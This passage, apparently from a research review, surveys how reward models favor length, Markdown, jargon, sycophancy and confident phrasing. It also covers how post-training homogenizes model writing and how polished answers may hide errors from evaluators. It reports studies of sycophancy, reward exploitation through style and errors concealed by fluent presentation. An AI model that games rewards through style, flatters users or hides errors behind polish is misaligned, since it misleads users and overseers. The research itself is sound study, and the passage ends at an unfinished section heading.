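Not every model favors length and formatting. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on easy pairs and 69.4% on hard ones, so it favored plainer answers. The correctness checks that Liu and colleagues describe come before the restyling. Summarizing an answer could therefore remove the error that made it wrong, or a step that made it right. This would make the reward models look less accurate than they are, though it wouldn't easily explain a result as low as 28%.

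### Hard-split scores since 2024

Some newer reward models do far better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a series that the company Skywork AI trained on 26 million preference pairs, selected with a combination of human and AI checking. The table compares several of these models with older ones and with a model from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which they trained on an earlier Skywork dataset as the starting point for a repair.

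| Reward model | Reported by | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Liu and colleagues | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | Liu and colleagues | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, earlier Skywork data | Wang and colleagues | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
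| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, with additional pairs | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The best of these models chooses the correct answer in 93.5% of hard pairs, so a reward model can avoid favoring length and Markdown over correctness. Training data alone doesn't explain the improvement. The two 8-billion-parameter models in the V2 series were trained on the same pairs, but the one built on Llama 3.1 scored 16 points higher on the hard split than the one built on Qwen3. In a comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026), the Llama version still had the highest overall RM-Bench score, 92.8%, a year after its release.

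Reward models can still favor style over correctness. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B in the ordinary way on a widely used public dataset, and it scored below chance on the hard split of RM-Bench. Developers have been able to measure their models against RM-Bench since 2024, but the only style features it tests are length and Markdown. A high score doesn't show how a reward model treats jargon, confident phrasing or an unfamiliar dialect.

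### Where reward models and people disagree

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features common in model-written text: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy) and vagueness. For each feature, they used the double-rewriting method to produce a pair of answers to each of 100 questions, one with more of the feature than the other. They scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data that Wang and colleagues used. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided.

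The reward models favored the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people favored it in only 33.7%. The models chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, and the vaguer answer in about 61% of pairs. They chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, so a strong preference for structure can match what readers want.

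The 47.5% rate for jargon means that the reward models did not favor jargon overall. They were nearly neutral on something that most people disliked. Their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the jargon pairs, compared with the roughly 49% expected if their choices were unrelated to people's.

The researchers then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the training data. When only one of two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Yet when the researchers added jargon to an otherwise similar answer, people rejected the version with jargon about four times out of five. A likely explanation is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise, while the rewriting added only the jargon. People noticed that the answer had become harder to read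 and no more useful, but the reward models had learned from data in which answers with jargon were preferred slightly more often.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the more sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models were close to people on sycophancy.

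All the questions were short and in English, and GPT-4o wrote all the answers. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these dealt with technical topics. With only 100 pairs per feature, differences of a few points mean little, but the gaps for length and jargon are much larger.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examines the format preferences of people, GPT-4 and open reward models. In 49,865 human votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of the winning answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of the losing ones. Lists appeared in 38.8% of winning answers and 31.7% of losing ones. GPT-4 favored bold text more strongly on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Bold text appeared in 42.8% of the answers it preferred and 16.8% of those it rejected. These comparisons don't control for other differences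 between the answers. LMSYS found that most of the apparent human preference for lists disappeared after it adjusted for length.

The researchers collected answers that contained a particular feature and paired each with a version that had the feature removed but was otherwise identical, making 200 pairs per feature. The table shows how often each judge preferred the version with the feature, counting ties as half, so 50% would mean no preference. "Affirmative" refers to an agreeable tone.

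| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |
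| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 21.0 |

Nearly all the judges strongly favored bold text, but they differed on emojis and exclamation marks. GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic favored every feature, conventional or not, which looks more like a preference for decoration than for convention. Some of the preference for lists may be justified, because removing a list can make an answer harder to follow.

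The reward model FsfairX shows how a slight imbalance in training data can become a strong preference, in this case against emojis. Emojis appeared in 0.49% of the preferred answers in its training data and 0.61% of the rejected ones. In the controlled pairs, the version with emojis scored higher only 15% of the time. The imbalance in the data may not be the only cause.

The researchers also implanted a preference deliberately. They removed every example with the feature they were testing from a public preference dataset, then trained a reward model on the rest. This model favored lists in 51% of test pairs. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer contained a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. The reward model favored lists in 71.5% of test pairs when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and in 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, the rate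 rose from 57.5% to 88% when added pairs made up 0.7% of the data.

The full dataset had about 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. So few examples were enough partly because the rest of the data contained no lists. The added answers also differed only in layout, so training could fit those labels only by giving lists a higher score. In an ordinary dataset, other examples would sometimes favor answers without lists. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn to prefer lists from very few consistent examples, but not that 100 careless labels would have the same effect in a large and varied dataset.

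### What persists in strong reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on DeBERTa, a much smaller kind of language model.

Fein and colleagues tested for length bias with school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. The first two averaged about 180 words and the padded version averaged 477. The DeBERTa model picked the correct answer more often when that answer was padded, but several of the newer models were more likely to pick the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. The developers of those newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and the researchers conclude that this can overcorrect.

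However, the newer models don't penalize length on every benchmark. On RewardBench 2, which is more varied, the Llama-based Skywork model's scores still correlated positively with length (0.27), though much less strongly than the DeBERTa model's (0.61). It is reasonable for a reward model to mark down a padded solution to a simple sum, but not to score it below a wrong answer.

All five models also scored confident phrasing higher. When the researchers opened the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. An assistant trained on these rewards would learn to drop its hedges whether or not it was right, so a confident tone would not show which of its answers were correct. The reward models also favored a wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time when a user suggested it, on questions they otherwise judged correctly.

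Finally, the researchers examined whether reward models favor the writing style of particular language models. Let *s*ₘ(*y*) be the average log-probability per byte that language model *m* assigns to an answer *y*, given the prompt. They subtracted the median for the other language models in a panel of ten:

$$\Delta s_m(y) = s_m(y) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y)$$

The result is high when an answer is more probable under model *m* than under the others, meaning it sounds like *m* in particular. Fein and colleagues then correlated this measure with the rewards for 4,800 answers. For each reward model, the correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how the answers ranked. But every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value for some language models, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation.

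Some of these correlations were positive and some negative, so the reward models didn't simply favor familiar styles. The measure also doesn't test for typicality bias, because subtracting the median removes whatever makes an answer probable under all ten models, which is most of what typicality means. The answers also differed in content, so a reward model may give higher scores to answers that sound like a certain language model because that model gives better answers. The researchers still warn that an assistant could get higher rewards from a reward model that happens to favor its style, without giving better answers.

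### Dialect and register

Most of these studies vary layout, length or tone. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) comes closer to testing register by comparing mainstream American English with African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. The researchers took 1,843 preference pairs from an established benchmark, translated the prompts and answers into AAL using a program with hand-written rules, and scored both versions with 17 reward models.

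All 17 reward models were less accurate on the AAL version, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. They were worse at telling a good answer from a bad one when the language was less familiar. Both answers in each pair were in the same dialect, so the drop doesn't reflect a preference for one style over another. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the exchange was in mainstream English, but in the AAL version it gave the higher score to an answer that gave out a PIN.

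When the researchers directly compared the two versions of each answer, every reward model scored the mainstream one higher on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. This held even when the user's prompt was in AAL, so these reward models would train an assistant to answer AAL in mainstream English. Some users may prefer that, although it doesn't excuse the lower accuracy. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than one that used standard English.

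Texts written by people gave a less clear result. The researchers scored 2,365 pairs in which the AAL version came from social media or transcribed speech and a person had translated it into mainstream English. Six reward models significantly favored the mainstream version, nine favored the AAL version, and two had no clear preference. Many of these preferences were very small. The reward models scored these texts without a prompt, which is unusual for them, so the results may not reflect how they treat AAL in conversation. Alternatively, the models may have penalized the machine-translated answers because those read unnaturally; in an earlier evaluation, speakers gave the program's respellings only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. In that case, the models were reacting more to odd text than to the dialect, which would still be a preference for conventional text but not necessarily a preference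 against AAL.

### A test in which the wording mattered little

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides contrary evidence. Each pair in the benchmark contains two good answers to a user's question. One addresses that user's particular needs, and the other was written to omit them. Reward models given no information about the user still chose the intended answer more often than chance. The researchers checked whether style revealed which answer was intended.

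The researchers had a language model paraphrase every answer, keeping the meaning but changing the vocabulary and sentence structure. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. It should have fallen more if the models' choices had depended on particular phrases. The researchers also trained two simple classifiers to pick out the intended answer from style alone. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words such as "the" and "of", and the other used features such as sentence length and punctuation. Neither got more than 65% right.

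Ma and colleagues conclude that the reward models were responding to meaning. The paraphrase result supports this, but the classifier result leaves some doubt. Classifiers that used only style scored up to 65%, while the six reward models scored between 59.5% and 68% on the same test. The classifiers had the advantage of training on pairs from this benchmark, and there is no evidence that the reward models used the same cues. Even so, style may still have contributed to the reward models' scores.

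The paraphrase test also has limits. Accuracy can stay the same while the results for individual pairs change, if those changes cancel out. Two of the reward models scored about six points lower on the original answers in this test than in the paper's main results, a larger difference than any effect of paraphrasing. The researchers also paraphrased both answers in each pair, so the test never compared a better answer with a worse but more polished one. The results are compatible with those of RM-Bench, because a reward model can rank answers by meaning when they are similar in style and still prefer the wrong answer when style favors it.

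### How OpenAI's models came to mention goblins

Outside researchers can rarely trace a commercial model's habit back to the reward that caused it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit in ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The words usually appeared in metaphors, and they became more common still with GPT-5.4.

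ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without it.

OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and checked how the rewards used in training had scored them. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. Presumably nobody intended to reward the words themselves. They were one way of sounding playful and were easy to repeat on any subject.

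The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI also found many creature words in the example answers it had used for the supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5. It describes a feedback loop in which a reward makes a phrase more common, the model's answers become training examples, and a later model learns the phrase by imitation. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

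OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit. This account comes from OpenAI, which inferred the spread from trends during training. Training the same model again without the reward would have been a stronger test.

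The goblin case shows that a reward for style can affect answers far outside the setting it was meant for, and that the effect can outlast the reward. It isn't evidence of a preference for conventional style, because talk of goblins is eccentric. The effect took months to trace, even though the word was so odd that employees and users kept reporting it. Growing use of bold text or numbered lists could spread in the same way, and few people would think to report it.

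## Models before and after training: does their writing become more alike?

If training rewards conventional style, models' writing should become more uniform. That could mean that one model's answers become more like each other, more like other models' answers, or more like ordinary human prose. One of these can happen without the others. For example, a model could give nearly the same answer every time in a style that no person or other model would use.

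### One measure for each claim

Researchers usually use *embeddings* to measure how similar a model's outputs are to each other and to other models' outputs. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The *cosine similarity* of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common.

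To measure how much one model's answers differ, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, generated 16 answers to each prompt and averaged the distance between every pair. For *K* answers with embeddings **e**₁ to **e**ₖ, each scaled to length one, the diversity is

$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_j\right)$$

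For likeness between models, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, averaged the similarity between one model's answers **a** and another model's answers **b** to the same prompt:

$$S = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{b}_j$$

For likeness to human prose, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, checked how much of a text already occurs in a large collection of public text from before 2023. Starting at each word *i*, they found the longest run of words that appears somewhere in the collection, and averaged the lengths ℓ of these runs over all *N* words:

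$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i$$

A four-word sentence scores 2.5 if the whole sentence occurs in the collection, because the runs are 4, 3, 2 and 1 words long. It scores 1.75 if every pair of neighboring words occurs but no run of three does.

Typicality is a separate quantity and need not move with any of these.

### Stories from each stage of training

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tracked typicality through the training of OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two open families of seven-billion-parameter models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Each of the seven copies wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, one of them about the last phone call ever made. Dropping 11 empty answers left 1,389 stories.

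They measured each story's average surprise per token under the base model of the other family. As with the entropy of code, a lower value means a more typical story. They always put the prompt before the story, because without it the opening words are hard to predict, which made short stories look more unusual than they were.

They also took each story's surprise under its family's final model and subtracted its surprise under the family's base model. A negative figure means the final model predicted the story better than the base model did. The table gives surprise in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms.

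| Family | Stage that wrote the stories | Surprise to an outside base model | Own final model minus own base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | Base | 1.915 | +0.434 |
| OLMo-2 | Supervised fine-tuning | −9.2% | −0.121 |
| OLMo-2 | Preference optimization (DPO) | −7.0% | −0.567 |
| OLMo-2 | Final (verifiable rewards) | −7.7% | −0.581 |
| Zephyr | Base | 2.105 | +0.243 |
| Zephyr | Supervised fine-tuning | −24.9% | −0.139 |
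| Zephyr | Preference optimization (DPO), final | −24.0% | −0.325 |

Post-training made OLMo-2's stories 7% to 9% less surprising per token and Zephyr's 24% to 25% less surprising. For Zephyr, the geometric mean probability of a token rose from about 12% to 21%. The entire decrease in surprise happened during supervised fine-tuning, and DPO slightly reversed it in both model families.

The last column keeps falling, which shows that DPO did change the writing. DPO moved the stories toward a style that the family's final model had learned, without making them easier for an outside model to predict. Models predict their own samples well, which exaggerates the figures for the base and final stages. But neither scoring model wrote OLMo-2's SFT and DPO stories, and the figure still fell from −0.121 after SFT to −0.567 after DPO.

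### The same models as judges

If training had also given these models a preference for predictable writing, they would pass it on whenever a developer used them to label data. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore had every copy judge 200 pairs of stories from the other family. They asked which story was better and took the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, averaged over both display orders. They then fitted

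$$p_x = a + b\,(s_x - s_y) + c\,(\log L_x - \log L_y)$$

where *p*ₓ is the probability of picking story *x* over story *y*, *s* is surprise and *L* is length. A negative *b* means that the judge favors the more predictable story.

For OLMo-2, *b* was −0.057 in the base model and −0.069 in the final one. The average pair differed by 0.40 nats, so predictability raised the preference for a story by about 2.3 percentage points before post-training and 2.8 after. For Zephyr, *b* rose from +0.024 to +0.076, a shift away from the predictable story. These estimates are rough because they come from only ten prompts. At 95% confidence, the preference for predictable stories could have grown by at most 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 on the pairs that differed most.

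Other judging habits changed more. When the researchers asked which story was more *creative*, both base models preferred an intact story to the same words in random order at least 88% of the time, but every post-trained copy failed this check. Zephyr's fine-tuned model picked the scrambled words 87% of the time. All seven copies passed when asked which story was better, even though the prompt mistakenly said "more better". Story length also affected the final judges' choices more than the base models'.

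Each pair combined stories from different training stages, so a preference for predictable stories is hard to separate from a preference for later stages. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make pairs from a single model that differed only in predictability, but the less predictable stories were often incoherent. In one, a river that "hasn't existed for centuries" still appears on the map. The two researchers rated eight such pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six. People may prefer typical text partly because it makes more sense.

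### Why preference labels cannot be the whole explanation

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes that annotators favor typical answers, and that optimization then sharpens the model toward outputs that were already probable under its base model. But stories from OLMo-2 and Zephyr became more predictable during supervised fine-tuning, before the models learned from any preference labels, so bias in the labels can't have caused that change. Later training on the labels did not make the stories more predictable to an outsider.

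Preference labels can't be the whole explanation, but they may still have contributed indirectly. Example answers often come from existing assistants already trained on preferences, and a rewarded habit can reach a later model through such examples, as it did with OpenAI's goblins. People who write or select example answers may also share the annotators' liking for familiar phrasing.

The results for judges come from small models, so they don't contradict the typicality bias found in human helpfulness ratings. They do count against the idea that a model's preference for typical text must grow as it writes more of it. Nik Khah and Bahreini studied only short fiction and two families of 7B models, and other tasks or training recipes could give different results.

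### What the example answers contribute

Karouzos and colleagues looked for the training stage at which one model's answers become more alike. They compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summarizing, programming, mathematics and stories. The Think versions reason at length before answering, the Instruct versions answer directly, and the RL-Zero versions were trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table shows changes in diversity, *D*, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

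| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93 |

The Think model lost most of its diversity by imitating 2.3 million worked answers from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct model started from this less diverse model and then imitated answers from a wider range of sources. This restored roughly 40% of the lost diversity, so fine-tuning can also make a model more varied. Preference optimization then removed more than a third of the Instruct model's remaining diversity. It had much less effect on the Think model, which had little diversity left. The preference labels matter in this case, though some came from a GPT model rather than people.

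The RL-Zero models stayed diverse but were less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety of wording, which often rose while variety of meaning fell. On story prompts, the Think model's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while *D*, the score for variety of meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An AI judge still preferred its stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Example answers that cover only a few kinds of story would produce this pattern, in which the model tells much the same story in many different words. A preference for conventional wording or layout would not obviously do so.

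Some of the loss in diversity was desirable, because training removes many wrong answers, which differ from one another. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test and about 60% in mathematics, but less than 10% on one programming test. Reduced diversity can also preserve errors. On TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers gave worse results than taking a single answer, because the models' answers had converged on the misconception.

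In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) also trace the loss of variety to training on example answers. They asked models of different sizes for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and had a language model label each story's setting, genre, main character and other features. Stories grew more varied with model size among base models but less varied among post-trained ones. When the researchers fine-tuned models themselves, using more example answers reduced the variety further. A larger model can match its training examples more closely, including their narrow range of subjects.

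*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, reports the opposite effect of more examples. It divides the probability of matching answers for a model, *C*(*q*), by the same probability for the target population, *C*(*p*). The ratio *R* is above 1 if the model repeats itself too much, and below 1 if it is *over-dispersed*, or more varied than the people it should imitate. For a single next token, the average ratio over many training runs is

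$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{V + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,p\cdot b}{C(p)}$$

Here *V* is the variance between runs, *p* is the list of true probabilities and *b* is the model's average error in each probability. The first two terms can't be negative, so they push toward repetition. The last term is negative when the model gives too little probability to common answers, and it can outweigh the others. In a test on an artificial language, small training sets left the models' output too varied, while most larger sets left it too repetitive.

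With real data, the researchers fine-tuned four small assistants on people's answers to opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of them had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four had medians within 10% of 1. On programming problems, two Qwen models started with more varied solutions than people's, and two Gemma models started with less varied ones. Fine-tuning moved both pairs toward the human level.

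These findings are compatible with those of Springer and colleagues if fine-tuning makes a model's output about as varied as its examples. Examples from thousands of survey respondents include disagreement, which may be missing when two AI models write all the examples. Human variety seems harder to match in more open-ended work. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares teaching materials written by models and by people, including essay feedback and mathematics problems. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' materials were still 78% more alike in their word sequences and 30% more alike in meaning than the human-written ones.

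### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chats and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from different companies, scored 0.81, and both described a line of phone cases as "sleek, without compromising". Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word, which is less surprising because they belong to the same family.

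The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would have come from one model.

Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of randomly paired answers, 0.1 to 0.2, for reference, but almost any two answers to the same request are more similar than that. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used a stricter comparison on answers from 43 of the original study's models. They paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

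Some convergence remains under this test. In the original study, pairs of answers from the same model exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often. But the lowest similarities between models, around 0.71, are about what one would expect from different ideas on the same subject. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the count of eight would be about 22 if answers didn't depend at all on which model wrote them.

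About 90% of the original answers compared time to a river, as did 80.5% of answers from 15 newer models. These figures are hard to interpret without a human comparison, because people have used the river metaphor since antiquity and nobody knows how often they would choose it for this prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people for answers to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

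Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open but mention shared training data and text from other models as possibilities. Reward models could also contribute. The researchers collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models agreed less with people on answers of similar quality. If a reward model gives different scores to two answers that people like equally, optimization will favor one even though people don't prefer it. However, almost any judge would agree less with people on such answers, because leaving out clearly good and clearly bad answers removes the easy cases.

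The stories from OLMo-2 and Zephyr provide more direct evidence of a shared style. Nik Khah and Bahreini repeated their final-minus-base comparison on each family's stories, using the other family's models. The two families' results correlated at 0.68 on OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 on Zephyr's. Training had therefore shifted both models toward much the same writing, even though they started from different base models.

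### More predictable, but less like human prose

Anand and colleagues found that the most predictable writing was the least ordinary, as measured by its overlap with a collection of older public text. They gave base models and their post-trained versions the same openings from human-written abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news, then compared the continuations with the originals, keeping only those of similar length. In all five genres, the human text overlapped most with the collection, followed by the base model's continuation and then the post-trained model's.

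The human texts have an advantage, since the collection may contain some of them. A base model might also score well by reciting passages from its training data. But AI-text detectors also separated post-trained models' writing from base models'. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the continuations from post-trained models and 9.2% of those from base models. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Language models wrote all of these texts, so the detectors were picking up something that post-training had added. Detectors are probably trained largely on assistants' answers, so the low rates for base models don't prove that base models write like people.

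A text can be more predictable than real cases and also less typical of them. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable result of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a surprise of 0.51 nats per toss. Real series have about 60 heads and average 0.67 nats per toss, so the all-heads series is easier to predict than nearly any real one but doesn't resemble them. Human writing also contains many choices that are not the most probable. A base model imitates that irregularity, whereas a post-trained model makes the probable choice more often.

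Models therefore converge on a style that is conventional for chatbot answers, with polished phrasing, hedges and a very regular structure. Annotators who compare such answers all day may come to see this style as normal, which would reinforce it.

### Rarer phrases in recent models

The newest models have moved away from ordinary prose in another direction. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) studied nine recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, and five smaller open ones. They collected 120 conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays, and counted features that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading. These include nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), long strings of nouns, relative clauses without "that", and inanimate subjects with verbs for living things (an asymmetry "bites").

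All nine recent models used more of these lifeless subjects and more rare word sequences than human writers. Most also had longer distances between related words and more stacked nouns. The human texts were film subtitles for conversation, Stack Exchange posts for coding and student essays on the same topics. Subtitles are an imperfect match for a chat with an assistant, so the researchers added a second comparison, using a program to translate each sentence into Japanese and back. This keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording.

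The rare sequences became less common after translation, so the models had used them where plainer wording would have meant the same thing. Machine translation's tendency to remove unusual wording from any text can't fully explain the drop, because translation changed the output of the Llama models and the Olmo base model very little. Within the Olmo family, the drop grew from the base model to the assistant to the reasoning model.

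Clark and colleagues suspect that training pushes models to pack more information into fewer words. Training on mathematics and code rewards a right answer whether or not anyone can follow the prose, and long answers use up limited space. To test whether such pressure can change grammar, they trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Almost every sentence could take a shorter or a longer form, such as with or without "that". They rewarded the model for correct sentences and penalized it for length.

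Without a KL penalty, every length penalty tested made the model use the short form almost always. With no length penalty, its preference for the short form varied between 0% and 100% across runs. A KL penalty made the shift more gradual but didn't prevent it. The model also began dropping "that" from constructions it wasn't trained on. The preference for short forms extended to only one of four unrelated constructions, and only without the KL penalty.

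The experiment shows that a length penalty can make a model's grammar denser, but not that one did so in GPT-5.6 or Claude. The researchers couldn't observe those models' training, and the experiment didn't produce the odder features, such as nouns used as verbs. Clark and colleagues point out that human feedback tends to reward longer answers, which makes human preference labels an unlikely source of this style. They think verifiable rewards are a more plausible cause. A reward that ignores style doesn't encourage readable prose. The problem may already be easing, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

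The rare phrases may be compatible with the predictable stories of OLMo-2 and Zephyr, because the studies used different measures. Clark and colleagues counted how often short word sequences occur in human text, while Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated each word's probability from the prompt and the words before it. A phrase can be rare in human writing and still be easy for a language model to predict in context. The models are also two to three years apart, and the later ones had far more training on tasks with checkable answers.

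### Users' own writing

What people write with a model's help can also become more uniform. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues examined Reddit stories, computer science abstracts and local news articles in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026). After ChatGPT's release, the complexity of the writing varied less from text to text in all three, although the abstracts had already been growing more alike. The amount of AI-written text predicted later declines in this variation for the stories and abstracts but not for the news. The researchers also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. The meaning stayed nearly the same, but the variation in complexity usually fell, and the statistically significant drops ranged from 21% to 50%. Users may not object to a model's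 effect on their writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on a model felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were as satisfied with them as people who wrote without one. Sourati and colleagues' study does not isolate reward as the cause of the uniformity, because it did not compare models trained with and without preference labels. A model that had only imitated polished examples might make people's writing more uniform in the same way.

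## Experiments on whether polished answers hide errors

Training on human approval may make a language model's errors harder to notice. This would be more serious than uniform prose, which is a mild problem if readers can still tell which answers are right. Errors have become harder to notice if evaluators accept a larger share of the model's wrong answers as correct after training than before. That share can rise even if the model gives fewer wrong answers overall.

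### Measuring hidden errors

Researchers measure this with the *false positive rate*, the percentage of wrong answers that evaluators accept:

$$\text{False positive rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, both before and after training. The table shows two ways approval could rise from 60% to 70%.

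| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approval | False positive rate | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| After: errors harder to spot | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| After: evaluators more lenient | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70% | 50% | 30% |

The false positive rate rises whether evaluators become more lenient toward all answers or only toward wrong ones. Evaluators who are more lenient toward all answers make no more mistakes than before, because they also accept more of the correct answers. If every additional approval goes to a wrong answer, the error rate rises by as much as the approval rate.

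An evaluator may accept a wrong answer because it comes with a persuasive argument, whose reasons or evidence may be false. A confident tone can also persuade, without adding any reasons. Conventional form, such as documentation or a tidy list, adds neither reasons nor confidence, so experiments on argument or tone are only indirect evidence about conventional style.

### Reading questions and programs

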